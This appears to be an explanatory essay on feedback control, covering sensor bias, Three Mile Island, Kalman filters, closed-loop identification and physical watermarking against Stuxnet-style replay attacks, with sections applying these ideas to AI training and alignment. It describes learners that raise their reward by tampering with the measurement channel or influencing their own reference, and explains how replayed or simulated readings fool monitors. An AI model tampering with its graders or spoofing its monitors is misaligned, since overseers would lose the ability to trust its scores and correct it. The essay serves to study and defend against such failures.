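# Tying feedback to a reference that the graded system cannot influence

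## What a feedback loop holds steady

A feedback controller measures what a system has produced, compares the measurement with a standard, and uses the difference to decide what to do next. Thermostats, autopilots and cruise controls work this way. Much AI training does too, with a score in place of the difference. A system under feedback gets better at whatever the feedback measures, which is usually the goal. But if the system can change the standard or alter the measurements used in the comparison, its score can rise while its work stays the same or gets worse.

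The remedy is to put the standard and the measurement beyond the system's influence and leave the system free to change everything else. The *reference* is the standard against which a system's result is compared, such as a thermostat setting or the correct answer to an exam question. The *measurement channel* is everything that carries information from the world to the comparison, including sensors, logs, reports and human ratings. A system has *influence* over something when a causal path runs from the system's actions to that thing. Researchers have given influence stricter mathematical definitions, but the causal one is enough for a thermostat. Feedback is *anchored* when the graded system can influence neither the reference nor the measurement channel.

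### The parts of a loop

A household furnace shows all the parts of a feedback loop. Pearson's textbook chapter *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control* opens with an example in which the air outside stays at 50°F and the thermostat starts at 55°F. At six in the morning, the setting goes up to 65°F. The furnace turns on and heats the room to slightly above 65°F, then shuts off. For the rest of the day, the temperature cycles in a narrow band around 65°F.

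The setting is the reference, also called the setpoint. The house is the *process*, and its room temperature is the output that the loop should control. Heat leaking out through the walls is a *disturbance*. The furnace is the *actuator*, the part that can change the output. A thermometer inside the thermostat is the *sensor*. The *controller* subtracts the sensor's reading from the reference to get the *error signal*, and switches the furnace on or off accordingly. The controller receives only the thermometer's reading, which can differ from the temperature elsewhere in the house. The textbook describes a real house where new ovens were put against the other side of the thermostat's wall. When dinner is baking on a cold day, the ovens warm the thermostat, the furnace stays off, and the study gets very cold.

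A loop like this is *closed*: the output comes back round to the controller. An *open-loop* controller acts without looking at the output at all, like a furnace on a timer. The same Pearson chapter compares the two with a cruise control. In its simplified car, each degree of throttle adds 10 mph, and each 1% of uphill grade takes away 5 mph. Let *r* be the desired speed, *y* the actual speed, *u* the throttle angle and *w* the grade in percent, so that *y* = 10*u* − 5*w*. The open-loop controller inverts the car's behaviour on the flat and sets *u* = *r*/10, which gives

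*y* = *r* − 5*w*.

The car does exactly 65 on level ground, 60 on a 1% hill, and 55 on a 2% hill. If the engine is 10% weaker than the designer assumed, the car runs 10% too slow.

The closed-loop controller reads the speedometer and sets *u* = 10(*r* − *y*). Substituting this into the equation for the car and solving for *y* gives

*y* = (100/101)*r* − (5/101)*w*.

Now the 1% hill slows the car by about a twentieth of a mile per hour instead of five miles per hour, and the designer doesn't need to know where the hills are. A weaker engine also has little effect on the car's speed. However, the car goes 64.4 mph instead of 65 on level ground, because this controller opens the throttle only in proportion to the error, so some error must remain to keep the throttle open.

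The textbook's car has a perfect speedometer. Suppose instead that it reads *b* mph too high. The open-loop car is unaffected, because its throttle doesn't depend on the speedometer. In the closed-loop car the throttle becomes *u* = 10(*r* − *y* − *b*), and the speed on level ground becomes (100/101)(*r* − *b*). With *b* = 5 the car does 59.4 mph. The loop divides a hill's effect by 101 but lets through 100/101 of the speedometer's error, so the car's speed depends much less on the road and the engine, and much more on the speedometer, than it did without feedback.

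### Why the true value settles at *r* − *b*

The leftover error of a proportional controller shrinks as its gain (the multiplier on the error) goes up, but the gain cannot go up for ever. In one example that Åström and Murray (2020), in *Feedback Systems*, work through, gains of 1, 2 and 5 leave errors of 50%, 33% and 17% of the desired change, and at a gain of 8 the system becomes unstable. The usual way out is *integral control*. The controller keeps a running total of past error and adds a correction in proportion to the total:

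*u*(*t*) = *k*ₚ *e*(*t*) + *k*ᵢ ∫ *e*(τ) dτ.

Here *e* is the error signal, *k*ₚ and *k*ᵢ are constants the designer chooses, and the integral runs from the start to the present. As long as an error persists, the integral keeps growing and the correction grows with it.

Åström and Murray give a short proof that this leaves no error once the loop settles. Suppose the control signal and the error both settle to constant values. If the error were not zero, the integral would keep growing without limit, and the control signal could not have settled. The proof assumes only that the loop reaches a steady state, which a badly tuned loop may fail to do. The process can be nonlinear or change over time, and the designer doesn't need to know much about it. The result covers most of industrial control. The same book cites a survey of more than a hundred boiler-turbine units in Guangdong, in which about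 98% of the controllers had an integral term.

What the proof drives to zero, though, is the error *signal*, the difference between the reference and the *measured* value. Let the sensor have a constant bias *b*, so that it reports *y* + *b* when the true value is *y*. Then

*e* = *r* − (*y* + *b*) = 0, and therefore *y* = *r* − *b*.

If a thermostat is set to 68°F and its thermometer reads 2 degrees high, the room settles at 66°F, even though the display shows 68°F and the error signal is zero. An ordinary thermostat only switches the furnace on and off and has no integral term, but its switching points shift by the same 2 degrees, so the room cycles around 66°F.

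The general equations for feedback give the same result. *Feedback Fundamentals* (Åström, 2020) shows that in the standard linear loop, a change in the reference reaches the true output multiplied by a factor *T*, and a measurement error reaches it multiplied by −*T*. The loop scales the effect of outside disturbances by a different factor, *S*, and *S* + *T* = 1. To suppress disturbances, a designer wants *S* near 0, but that puts *T* near 1, so nearly all of the sensor's error passes into the output. With integral control, *S* is exactly 0 and *T* exactly 1 for constant signals, so a constant bias passes through in full. Better tuning therefore cannot remove the bias, because a loop that tracks its reference more closely also reproduces more of the sensor's error.

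Even a cleverer controller could not work out that the thermometer is wrong without information from somewhere else. The reference and the bias enter the error signal only in the combination *r* − *b*, so a thermometer that reads 2 degrees high has the same effect on the furnace as a dial turned down by 2 degrees. *Setpoint tracking with actuator offset and sensor bias* (Chandrasekar and Bernstein, 2007) shows that no loop with one input and one output can be made to reach its setpoint when the actuator has a constant offset and the sensor a constant bias, even with controllers on both the path to the process and the path back from it. Filtering out the constant part of the sensor's signal would remove the bias, but it would also remove the evidence of the offset.

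A loop also does not hold steady anything that its error signal leaves out. A lecture in MIT's *Dynamic System Modeling and Control Design* (2025) adds integral control to a vehicle that has to keep a set distance to one side. In a steady sideways wind, the distance error goes to zero, but the vehicle travels at a permanent angle to its course. The same lecture proves that no stable controller can cancel every possible constant disturbance in every variable at once. Someone therefore has to choose which quantity the loop will hold steady, and the others shift to make that possible.

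### The valve light at Three Mile Island

Unlike a biased thermometer, which still responds to the room's temperature, a control panel light at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania did not respond to the position of the valve it was supposed to monitor. On March 28, 1979, pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system, and a relief valve opened to let steam out, as designed. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. The operators thought the light meant that the valve had closed. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, which reported that October, found that the light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it.

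The plant added the light after the same valve had stuck open a year earlier, according to the findings in the commission's full report (the copy held by the US nuclear regulator, the NRC). The light displayed the commands sent to the valve, although the problem had been that the valve did not obey them. In its summary, IChemE, the chemical engineers' institution, lists the missing position indicator among the root causes and writes that a command to close "is not an adequate proxy".

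A loop is *closed through the world* when the returning information originates in the result. For the valve, that would mean a path from the command to the valve, from the valve's actual position to a sensor, and from the sensor to the light. A loop is *cut short* when the returning information branches off before it reaches the result, so that it reflects only what the system did or ordered. The test is whether the reading would change if the valve jammed. It would with a position sensor, but when the valve jammed at Three Mile Island, the light showed the same thing it would have shown if the valve had worked.

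This condition is stricter than the textbook one. Himel (1997), in *Feedback*, a review for builders of particle accelerators, calls a loop closed if changing the actuator directly affects what the sensor reads. His contrasting example is a ring whose magnets are set from the tunnel's temperature, because measuring the beam property itself would disrupt the experiments. The magnets do not warm the tunnel, so a mistake in their settings never affects the thermometer reading. A careless reading of Himel's test would count the valve light as closing the loop, since every command to the valve did change the light, but the effect has to travel through the process under control. In the thermostat's notation, cutting the loop short lets the bias *b* take whatever value makes the error vanish, instead of staying fixed. That may well be worse than having no feedback, because an operator with a blank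 panel knows to go and look.

The commission was careful to treat the light as one cause among several. Other evidence was available, some of it from instruments that did respond to the valve. The temperature in the pipe downstream of the valve had been well above 130°F for weeks, high enough that the plant's own procedures called for shutting a backup valve, but nobody had shut it. More important, the reactor's emergency cooling came on automatically, and the operators cut it back from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. They had learned to keep the water in one tank, the pressurizer, at a specified level, and they feared that the system was filling up. The commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage if they had left the emergency cooling alone, even with the valve stuck open. Here too, the operators were diligently running a feedback loop by hand, but the pressurizer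 level they were controlling no longer indicated how much water was in the core, which was losing it.

### Three ways to make the error vanish

A system might bring the error in *e* = *r* − (*y* + *b*) to zero by changing any of three quantities. It can change *y*, the outcome, by heating the room, which is the loop's purpose. It can change *b* by altering the measurement channel. It can also change *r*, the reference, and the error signal is the same in all three cases.

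The Pearson textbook recounts a piece of folklore about the measurement channel. A new worker at a nitroglycerin factory had to control the temperature of a batch by hand and was told to keep "that reading" below 300 degrees. On his rounds, the supervisor found the batch dangerously hot and the worker keeping the reading below 300 by holding the thermometer under the cold tap. They got out just before the explosion. This is an example of *tampering*, which means raising one's score by changing the reference, the measurement channel or the grader (which compares the two and produces the score) instead of doing the task.

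Influence over the reference can be harder to spot, because it doesn't require anyone to behave oddly. The same book describes newer thermostats that learn their own setpoint. A motion detector registers when people are at home, and the device infers from the pattern what temperature they want and when. If such a thermostat heated a house poorly, the family might start spending its evenings elsewhere. The motion detector would then detect no one, the learned setpoint would drop, and the thermostat would meet it easily. The device's poor performance would have lowered the standard for judging it by changing the family's behaviour, without any part malfunctioning.

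The sensor's reading should respond to the system's actions, but only through their effect on the outcome. A thermometer that the furnace could not affect would be useless for controlling the furnace, but the furnace should change the reading only by warming the room. Because the sensor and the process share a physical environment, the process could also affect the sensor directly, so engineers have to prevent this and keep checking that they have.

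### From controllers to learners

Machine learning has the same parts under other names. In *reinforcement learning*, a system tries things, receives a numerical score for each attempt, and changes itself to score higher. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose actions, and the *reward function* is the rule that assigns the score.

| Part of the loop | Thermostat | Learning system |
|---|---|---|
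| Reference | The setting on the dial | A correct answer, or a rater's idea of a good one |
| Controller | Switching logic | Policy |
| Process | The house | The task and its surroundings |
| Measurement channel | Thermometer | Program output, logs, human ratings |
| Comparison | Subtraction | Grader |
| What comes back | Error signal | Reward |

Take a language model in training on mathematics problems. It answers the same problem sixteen times, a grader compares each final answer with an answer key, and correct attempts get 1 and wrong ones 0. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters θ, by a rule of roughly this form:

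Δθ = α (*R* − *R̄*) ∇ log π(*a*|*s*).

*R* is the score of one attempt and *R̄* is the average over all sixteen. The last factor is the direction to move the parameters to make the policy π more likely to produce the attempt *a* when given the problem *s*. The constant α sets the size of the step. The update makes attempts that scored above the average more likely and those that scored below it less likely. The score is the only part of the formula that depends on how the attempt turned out, so whether the model reasoned well, guessed, or found the answer key in a stray file matters only through *R*.

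A thermostat's controller stays the same while the room changes, but in reinforcement learning the feedback changes the controller, and this alters the effect of a sensor error. Write the score as *R* = *V* + *b*, where *V* is the score that the attempt deserved and *b* is the error added by a faulty channel. If *b* is the same for every attempt, it appears in both *R* and *R̄* and cancels. A rater who gives every attempt an extra point therefore does no harm to the learner, whereas a thermometer that reads 2 degrees high keeps the room 2 degrees too cold. If *b* differs between attempts, the rule pushes the policy towards a large *b* as strongly as towards a large *V*. A thermostat cannot discover that cooling its own thermometer keeps the furnace burning, but a learner that tries many actions and keeps what scores well can find actions that raise *b*, even if nobody intended it to.

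### Alignment as a control problem

In 2025 the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, should be treated as a problem of feedback control throughout a system's life. He was concerned with systems that keep learning after release, and with AI that improves itself over many rounds. Much of the earlier thinking assumed that developers would have to load exactly the right values at the start and hope that these survived every later change. Millidge compared this to aiming a rocket at Mars at precisely the right angle and never adjusting its course. Real spacecraft reach Mars by measuring their deviation and correcting it on the way. Without those corrections, small gusts in the atmosphere would grow into misses of millions of kilometres, and a physicist who didn't know about course correction could prove the trip impossible.

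He drew three hopes from control theory. Feedback makes the starting point matter much less, so sensible but imperfect values might be enough at first. It can also work with a poor model of the process, which helps when nobody knows how self-improvement would unfold. And a controller can be far simpler than the thing it controls, so weaker systems might keep a stronger one on course. In his account, the sensors would be safety evaluations and tools for inspecting a model's internal workings, and the actuators would be further training and direct edits to the model. Delay can destabilise any loop, but it would be manageable if developers paused the system after each round to test and correct it.

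The cruise control example supports Millidge on the hills and the engine, because a closed loop can work without a precise model of the process it controls. But it can't correct for errors in the reference or the sensor. A loop of the kind Millidge describes would bring a system from a wide range of starting points to *r* − *b*, so developers would need precision in the target and the evaluations instead of at launch. Millidge listed how to define the target, and deviation from it, among the unanswered questions. He also wanted to start from a system that is already fairly well aligned, so that it would help the controller or at least not work against it, which amounts to assuming that the system will not influence *b*.

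The deepest objection concerns the reference, *r*. Mission planners know where Mars is, but nobody can write down what people want from a very capable AI system in circumstances no one has yet met, and often the people themselves do not know. One reply is that the system can keep collecting evidence of what people want as conditions change, and use it to correct itself. This would keep the reference up to date, and it may be unavoidable. But people would then be working out what they want while living with the system and hearing its advice, so the system could influence its own reference, much as in the house with the self-adjusting thermostat.

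## How engineers keep a control loop tied to the world

Control theorists rule out the self-adjusting thermostat's problem by how they define the task. *Output regulation* is the branch of control theory concerned with making a process follow a changing reference despite disturbances. Its equations put the reference and the disturbances in a separate system, the *exosystem*, which acts on the process but receives no input from it.

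### References from an exosystem

*Data-Driven Output Regulation via Internal Model Principle* (2024) gives the standard equations for a linear process:

*x*′ = *Ax* + *Bu* + *Ev*

*e* = *Cx* + *Du* + *Fv*

*v*′ = *Sv*.

A prime marks a rate of change, and the capital letters are fixed tables of numbers. The state of the process is *x*, which for a house would include the air and wall temperatures. The control signal is *u*, and *v* contains everything that comes from outside. Part of *v* disturbs the process through *E*, as the weather disturbs a house. Another part supplies the reference, which equals −*Fv*, so *e* is the output minus the reference. The third equation contains neither *x* nor *u*, so nothing the furnace or thermostat does can change *v*.

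A thermostat shows why the room's temperature should not influence the dial setting. Suppose a house loses no heat, and a controller warms the room in proportion to the gap between the dial setting *r* and the room temperature *y*, so that *y*′ = *k*(*r* − *y*). If the dial also drifts towards the room's temperature, with *r*′ = *g*(*y* − *r*), the gap closes at the rate *k* + *g*, while *gy* + *kr* stays constant. When *g* = *k*, a room at 55°F and a dial at 65°F meet at 60°F. The gap closes twice as fast as it would with a fixed dial, so anyone comparing the two thermostats by their error signals would prefer the one with the moving dial.

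The equation *v*′ = *Sv* is only an assumption, though. It holds for a house if somebody has built the dial so that the room cannot turn it.

### The internal model principle

In 1976, Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham established a condition that a controller for a linear system must meet to follow an outside reference exactly. If the controller must bring the error to zero even when the process differs somewhat from the designer's description of it, it must contain a part that can by itself generate the same kind of signal as the exosystem. This is the *internal model principle*. *The Internal Model Principle for Systems with Unbounded Control and Observation* (2014) states that a feedback controller that keeps the loop stable solves this problem if and only if it contains such a part.

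When tracking is exact, the error signal that feeds the controller is zero. The process still needs a control signal that changes as the reference changes, so the controller has to generate that signal without any input. For a constant reference, integral control is enough, because an integrator's output stays constant when its input is zero.

One integrator is not enough for a moving reference. If the dial in the lossless house rises by 1 degree an hour, and the controller warms the room by 2 degrees an hour for each degree of error, the room will always lag half a degree behind the dial, because it needs that error to rise as fast as the dial. A second integrator can keep the room rising steadily without an error, so it removes the lag if the loop stays stable. A reference that swings up and down once a day needs an oscillator with a period of one day.

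A controller with an internal model still needs the outside reference. An oscillator inside the controller supplies the shape of the signal, but the size of the swings and the timing of their peaks have to come in through the error.

The controller's copy of the exosystem has to be exact, which is the method's weak point. An oscillator that runs 1% fast gains a whole cycle every hundred cycles, so the feedback has to keep correcting it, and the error never quite disappears. In *Regulation without calibration*, Sepulchre, Cecconi and colleagues (2025) call an exact replica of the exosystem an unrealistic requirement in practice. They point out that the integrator, the theory's great success, has no parameter to calibrate. A controller could estimate the missing parameters while it runs, but in their reading of the field's history, such adaptation has made controllers less robust.

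They suggest controlling only the timing of discrete events, such as the moments when a pendulum passes through the vertical, and letting the path between them vary, though they say no theory of this exists yet. One of their motivating examples is an experiment that Mainen and Sejnowski published in 1995, in which the same brain cell received the same electrical stimulus 25 times. When the current was constant, only the first few spikes lined up from trial to trial. When the current fluctuated, with the same fluctuations each time, the spikes came at nearly the same moments in every trial because the changing input kept correcting the cell's timing.

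### Position fixes against drift

Estimates of position drift in the same way. In *dead reckoning*, a navigator starts from a known position and adds up the distance covered since, using estimates of speed, heading and elapsed time. An aircraft's inertial navigation system does this with its own motion sensors. Each step adds a small error, and the method has no way to remove earlier errors.

Suppose each step adds an independent error with a variance of 1. Variance is the average squared error, so its square root is a typical error. Variances of independent errors add, so after 100 steps the variance is 100 and the typical error is 10, and after 400 steps the typical error is 20. The error grows without limit, and better motion sensors only slow the growth.

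An outside position fix, from a lighthouse or a satellite, stops it. A fix has an error of its own, but that error does not build up from one fix to the next. Let the fix have variance 4, twice the typical error of a single step of dead reckoning, and let one arrive at every step. A *Kalman filter* is the standard method for combining the two. It takes a weighted average of the predicted position and the fix, with weight *K* on the fix. If the prediction has variance *M* and the fix has variance *R*, and their errors are independent, the average has variance

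(1 − *K*)²*M* + *K*²*R*.

The choice *K* = *M*/(*M* + *R*) makes this as small as possible and gives

*P* = *MR*/(*M* + *R*).

Before the next fix arrives, another step of dead reckoning adds 1, so *M* = *P* + 1. In the long run the variance after each fix must equal the variance after the one before. With *R* = 4,

*P* = 4(*P* + 1)/(*P* + 5), which simplifies to *P*² + *P* − 4 = 0,

and the positive solution is *P* = (√17 − 1)/2, or about 1.56.

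The typical error therefore settles at 1.25 instead of growing for ever, and the variance of 1.56 is well below the 4 that the fixes would give alone. The weight *K* comes out at 0.39, so at each step the filter moves its estimate 39% of the way from the prediction to the fix. The filter also recovers quickly after a gap. If a navigator had gone 100 steps without a fix, the first one would cut the variance from 101 to 3.8 and the second would cut it to 2.2. Even one fix every ten steps is enough to stop the drift, with the variance climbing to about 13 before each fix and dropping to about 3 after it.

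Aircraft combine inertial and satellite navigation in this way. The inertial unit provides frequent updates, including during gaps in the satellite signal, and the satellite position corrects the drift that has built up.

The calculation depends on the fix being independent of the position it corrects. Suppose a faulty receiver has lost the satellites and returns the navigation system's own predicted position as the fix. Averaging the prediction with a copy of itself leaves it unchanged, whatever the weights, so the true variance grows by 1 at every step and reaches 100 after 100 steps. The filter still computes a variance of 1.56, because its formula uses *M* and *R* and doesn't depend on the fixes. Like the valve light at Three Mile Island, the display would give the crew false confidence, showing a typical error of 1.25 when the true one was 10.

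Engineers can catch a crude echo because real fixes disagree with predictions by a known amount. In this example, the variance of the disagreement should be *M* + *R*, about 6.6, so a run of near-perfect agreement is a sign of trouble. But they can't catch a fix that is wrong by the same distance every time, because the filter would absorb more than nine tenths of the offset within five steps, after which prediction and fix would agree as well as they should.

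### Separating the process from its controller

Engineers also need data to learn how a process responds to its controls, and feedback can ruin the data. Take a furnace with a controller. Let *y* be the room's deviation from the desired temperature, *u* the furnace's output above or below its usual level, and *v* the effect of the weather. Each unit of furnace output adds *b* degrees, and the controller turns the furnace up by *k* units for each degree that the room is too cold:

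*y* = *bu* + *v* and *u* = −*ky*.

(In this example *b* is the strength of the furnace. In the thermostat examples it stood for the sensor's bias.) Set *b* = 2 and *k* = 0.5. An engineer who doesn't know *b* collects a year of readings and fits a straight line for *y* against *u*. Solving the two equations gives

*y* = *v*/(1 + *bk*) = *v*/2 and *u* = −*kv*/(1 + *bk*) = −*v*/4.

Every reading lies exactly on the line *y* = −2*u*. The slope is −1/*k*, which depends only on the controller, not on the furnace. Read as the effect of heating, it would mean that each unit of heating cools the room by 2 degrees. The slope is negative because the controller ran the furnace hardest on the coldest days.

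Neither more data of the same kind nor a better fitting method will help, because for any value of *b*, the weather *v* = *y* − *bu* would have produced exactly the same readings. The mistake is harder to suspect because the fit is perfect.

The remedy is to add a signal to the furnace's input from outside the loop. Let *u* = −*ky* + *r*, where *r* is a series of random nudges that somebody draws in advance, without regard to the weather or the room. Turning the dial up and down at random would do, since that changes *u* in the same way. Now

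*y* = (*br* + *v*)/(1 + *bk*) = *r* + *v*/2

*u* = (*r* − *kv*)/(1 + *bk*) = *r*/2 − *v*/4.

Because *r* and *v* are independent, the covariance of *y* with *r* (a measure of how far the two move together) picks up only the *r* in *y*, and it equals the variance of *r*. The covariance of *u* with *r* is half that. Their ratio is

cov(*y*, *r*)/cov(*u*, *r*) = *b* = 2.

The nudges don't correct the estimate if the engineer still fits *y* against *u*. When the nudges vary as much as the weather, the ordinary slope is 1.2, between the controller's −2 and the furnace's 2. To recover the furnace's slope, the engineer uses *r* to isolate the part of the furnace's output that the weather did not cause. Statisticians call such a signal an *instrumental variable*.

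Independence matters as much here as it did for the position fix. If the family turns the dial up in cold weather, *r* is correlated with the weather. Suppose they add half a unit for every degree by which the weather cools the house, in addition to random adjustments as variable as the weather. The ratio then gives 1.33 instead of 2, and the error can't be detected from *y* and *u*.

The nudges also disturb the room, and every later use of the idea has the same drawback. Nudges a tenth the typical size of the weather's effect raise the variance of the room's temperature by 4%, and 10,000 independent readings then give *b* to within about 0.2. Nudges as large as the weather's effect would narrow that to 0.02 but make the variance five times as large.

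Engineers often have to work with the loop closed. *Small Noise Analysis of Non-Parametric Closed-Loop Identification* (2024) notes that the process may be unstable without its controller, or that switching the controller off may be unsafe or too expensive. It also names the correlation that feedback creates between input and output as one of the central problems of the field. A lecture from Linköping University splits the input into a part that comes from the reference and a part that comes from the noise, as in the furnace example.

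Besides random nudges, another answer to this old problem is to choose the model that best predicts the next output. Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström (1977), in *Identification of processes in closed loop*, wrote that the failure of certain common methods had caused confusion about whether a process could be identified under feedback at all. They showed that this approach works in a number of cases, with no separate treatment of the feedback. According to *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2026), however, such direct methods can require a correct model of the noise as well as of the process, or the feedback will bias the result.

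Recent work still relies on the outside signal. *Finite-Time Markov-Parameter Identification of LTI Systems Using Non-Causal FIR Models* (2026) uses a known, injected excitation as the instrument. This is essentially the furnace calculation extended to processes with memory. The neural method also fits its model to the outside signal and the output, without using the noisy input. For linear processes, this can recover the right answer with any kind of noise, provided the model is flexible enough and the excitation is rich enough. For nonlinear processes, it reduces the bias but doesn't remove it, because the process mixes the outside signal with the noise in ways that a simple covariance cannot separate.

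### A secret signal in the controls

The same nudges can test whether a sensor's readings reflect the process. Suppose someone disconnects the room's thermometer and feeds the controller last week's readings. Those readings don't depend on today's nudges, so cov(*y*, *r*) is zero, and the furnace seems to have no effect on the room.

Engineers took up this idea after a real attack showed the need for it. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, made the centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant spin fast enough to tear themselves apart. According to *Dynamic Watermarking* (Satchidanandan and Kumar, 2016), the worm recorded the plant's sensor values for 21 seconds before each attack and replayed them in a loop during the attack, so the alarm software and the people in the control room saw a normal plant. An attacker who does this doesn't need to understand the process, because the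 replayed values are real readings from normal operation.

Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli had proposed a defence against such replays in 2009, before Stuxnet came to light. In this method, now called *physical watermarking*, the controller adds a small random signal to its commands, and the operators check that the signal's effects appear in the measurements. Encryption shows that a reading came from a particular sensor and that nobody altered it on the way, but a sensor under an attacker's control can still sign and encrypt a false reading.

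Satchidanandan and Kumar turned the idea into a pair of tests with a proof. In their simplest case, the process has a single state *x*, which changes from one moment to the next as

*x*[*t*+1] = *ax*[*t*] + *bu*[*t*] + *w*[*t*+1],

where *w* is random noise with variance σ²_w. The sensor should report *x* but may report something else, *z*. The actuator applies *u*[*t*] = *g*(*z*[*t*]) + φ[*t*]. The first part is the ordinary control rule, which everyone may know. The second is the watermark, a fresh random number at each moment with variance σ²_φ. Its distribution is public too, but only the actuator knows the numbers.

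Without φ, the operators could not detect a malicious sensor that faked its readings well. The sensor has its own past reports and the rule *g*, so it could compute every command. It could then ignore the real process, simulate one that obeys the same equation with made-up noise, and report readings that are statistically indistinguishable from real ones.

To check for this, the actuator computes the part of each new reading that the old reading and the control rule do not explain:

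*q*[*t*+1] = *z*[*t*+1] − *az*[*t*] − *bg*(*z*[*t*]).

For an honest sensor, *q* is the watermark's effect plus the noise, *b*φ + *w*. So over a long run two things must hold:

average of (*q* − *b*φ)² = σ²_w

average of *q*² = *b*²σ²_φ + σ²_w.

The left-hand condition in the table below checks that subtracting the watermark leaves only noise of the right size, and the right-hand condition checks the total. The numbers come from the equations with *b* = 1, a noise variance of 1 and a watermark variance of 0.5.

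| What the sensor reports | Average of (*q* − *b*φ)² | Average of *q*² |
|---|---|---|
| The true state | 1 | 1.5 |
| A recording that carries an earlier watermark | 2 | 1.5 |
| A simulation with noise of variance 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| A simulation with noise of variance 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A simulation by someone who knows φ | 1 | 1.5 |

The recording has the right total variance because it contains a watermark of the right strength. But that watermark isn't today's, so subtracting today's watermark increases the variance instead of reducing it. A simulation can pass the left-hand test if its author reduces the noise, but then its total variance is too small.

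Satchidanandan and Kumar prove that no other strategy does better. Let *d* be what the sensor adds to the honest value, so that *q* = *b*φ + *w* + *d*. To pass both tests, *d* must be uncorrelated with φ. The sensor, which observes the real process, can work out the sum *b*φ + *w* but cannot tell how much of it is watermark and how much is noise. Its best estimate of *w* is a fixed fraction of the sum, two thirds in the example. Anything it builds from the sum that correlates with the noise must therefore correlate with the watermark too. So *d* must be uncorrelated with both, and it can then pass the left-hand test only if its average square is zero. The result holds even if all the sensors are dishonest and work together.

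The guarantee applies to the average distortion over unlimited time. If a sensor gives false readings for a minute and accurate ones forever after, its average distortion is zero, but a minute may be long enough to wreck a centrifuge. In practice, the operators use thresholds over finite windows and accept some false alarms and some delay. The proof also assumes that the actuator has not been compromised and that the operators know *a*, *b* and the size of the noise.

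### Detection rates and their price

The watermark is a disturbance that the operators inflict on their own process. For a control rule *u* = *fx* and a stable loop, Satchidanandan and Kumar give the average squared output as

(σ²_w + *b*²σ²_φ)/(1 − (*a* + *bf*)²).

Without the watermark, the second term in the numerator disappears. The watermark in the table therefore raises the average squared output by 50%, however well the loop is tuned. A weaker watermark raises it less but takes longer to detect a recording. For the left-hand test, the jump that a recording causes reaches three times the test's random scatter after about 18 readings with the 50% watermark, and after about 1,800 with a 5% watermark.

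Much of the later research has looked for a better trade-off between detecting attacks and maintaining control performance. Mo, Chabukswar and Sinopoli (2014), in *Detecting Integrity Attacks on SCADA Systems*, describe countermeasures that raise the probability of detection "by conceding control performance". *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design* (2019) treats the trade-off as an optimisation problem and measures the lost performance with a standard cost function for control systems. *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) extends the design to nonlinear processes, balancing detection against lost performance, and tests it in simulation.

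In *A Practical Physical Watermarking Approach to Detect Replay Attacks in a CPS*, Ahmed, Palleti and Mishra (2022) describe one of the few trials on real equipment, run on a scaled-down city water network. They imagined a thief who draws water from a pipe and hides the loss by replaying old readings. They set the inlet valves of six consumer tanks to random openings between 25% and 45% and looked for matching changes in flow. The detector compared the distribution of recent unexplained differences with the one it expected. With windows of 250 readings, it caught every replay at five of the tanks but only 71% at the sixth. With windows of 10 readings, it caught 53% to 88%.

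Watermarking the valves has physical drawbacks. Moving a valve barely changed the flow when it was less than about 20% open or more than 45% open, so a watermark in those ranges would have been invisible. The experimenters also had to override the valves' normal controllers, although they chose the range so that each tank still got enough water on average. Moving the valves more often uses more power and wears them out sooner, and the method doesn't suit equipment that is only ever fully on or fully off. The high detection rates are for attacks that are easier to detect, because the replayed recordings contained no watermark. Ahmed and colleagues left attackers who record a watermarked system to future work.

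A fixed watermark disturbs the machine constantly, though attacks are rare. *DynaMark* (Aftabi, Hanchate and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning to adjust the watermark's strength while a machine tool runs. The learned policy keeps the watermark weak in normal operation and strengthens it when the detector's estimated probability of an attack rises. In a simulated mass on a spring, a strong fixed watermark detected attacks well but disturbed the motion more, while a weak one disturbed it less but was slow and unreliable at detecting attacks. On a physical stepper motor, the estimated probability of an attack reached 1 within five readings of the start of a replay attack. In a simulation of the same motor, the 2019 online design settled on a watermark so weak that it raised almost no alarms. That design assumes a process with fixed linear behaviour, but the motor's behaviour changes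 with speed and direction.

Adapting the watermark's strength has a drawback that a fixed watermark avoids. The policy sets the strength partly from the measurements, which an attacker may control. An attacker who forged reassuring readings would have some influence over the watermark's strength, though not over the random numbers themselves.

By late 2026, researchers had extended the technique to robots that steer by camera, for which nobody can write down an equation like the one for *x*. In *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers*, Parameshwaran, Aftabi and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to predict how a compressed version of the camera image should change after each watermarked command. In their simulation, a robot arm reaches for a target while avoiding a person's moving arm, and an attacker replaces the live video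 with a recording. The detector caught the replay in 29 of 30 episodes, after a median of 1.23 seconds, and in the remaining episode it had raised a false alarm before the attack began. Without the watermark, it caught none of 30. With the watermark, it also raised false alarms in 6 of 30 episodes with no attack, which is a lot for a machine that stops whenever the alarm persists.

Stopping protects the person. In a separate test under replay, the robot came within 3 centimetres of the person's arm in 20 of 30 episodes when it kept following the false video, and in none when a persistent alarm made it brake. The braking routine relies on the robot's own readings of its position and speed rather than on the camera, and Parameshwaran and colleagues assume the attacker cannot alter those readings. So the watermark can expose a corrupted channel, but the robot needs a second, uncorrupted channel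 to stop safely.

### Keeping the watermark out of reach

The last row of the table is identical to the first. Someone who knows the random numbers as they are drawn can simulate a process that responds to them, and both tests will pass. Parameshwaran and colleagues explicitly assume that their attacker sees and replaces the camera images but cannot observe the watermark. *Detecting integrity attacks on control systems* criticizes earlier designs for assuming that attackers would not use live access to the system's communication channels. Such access lets an attacker read some of the real commands and measurements as they pass and construct convincing false ones. The paper proposes a watermark that is more robust against attackers who can access only part of the traffic.

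A watermark can also lose its secrecy gradually. In the water network, holding each of the watermark's valve positions for longer saved energy and reduced wear, but it gave an observer more time to learn the current position and imitate its effects.

The test can fail without an attacker. At Three Mile Island, a random test signal added to the valve commands would have appeared immediately in the valve's indicator light, even with the valve stuck open, because the light was wired to the command. Satchidanandan and Kumar's tests work because the random signal can reach the sensor only through the physical process.

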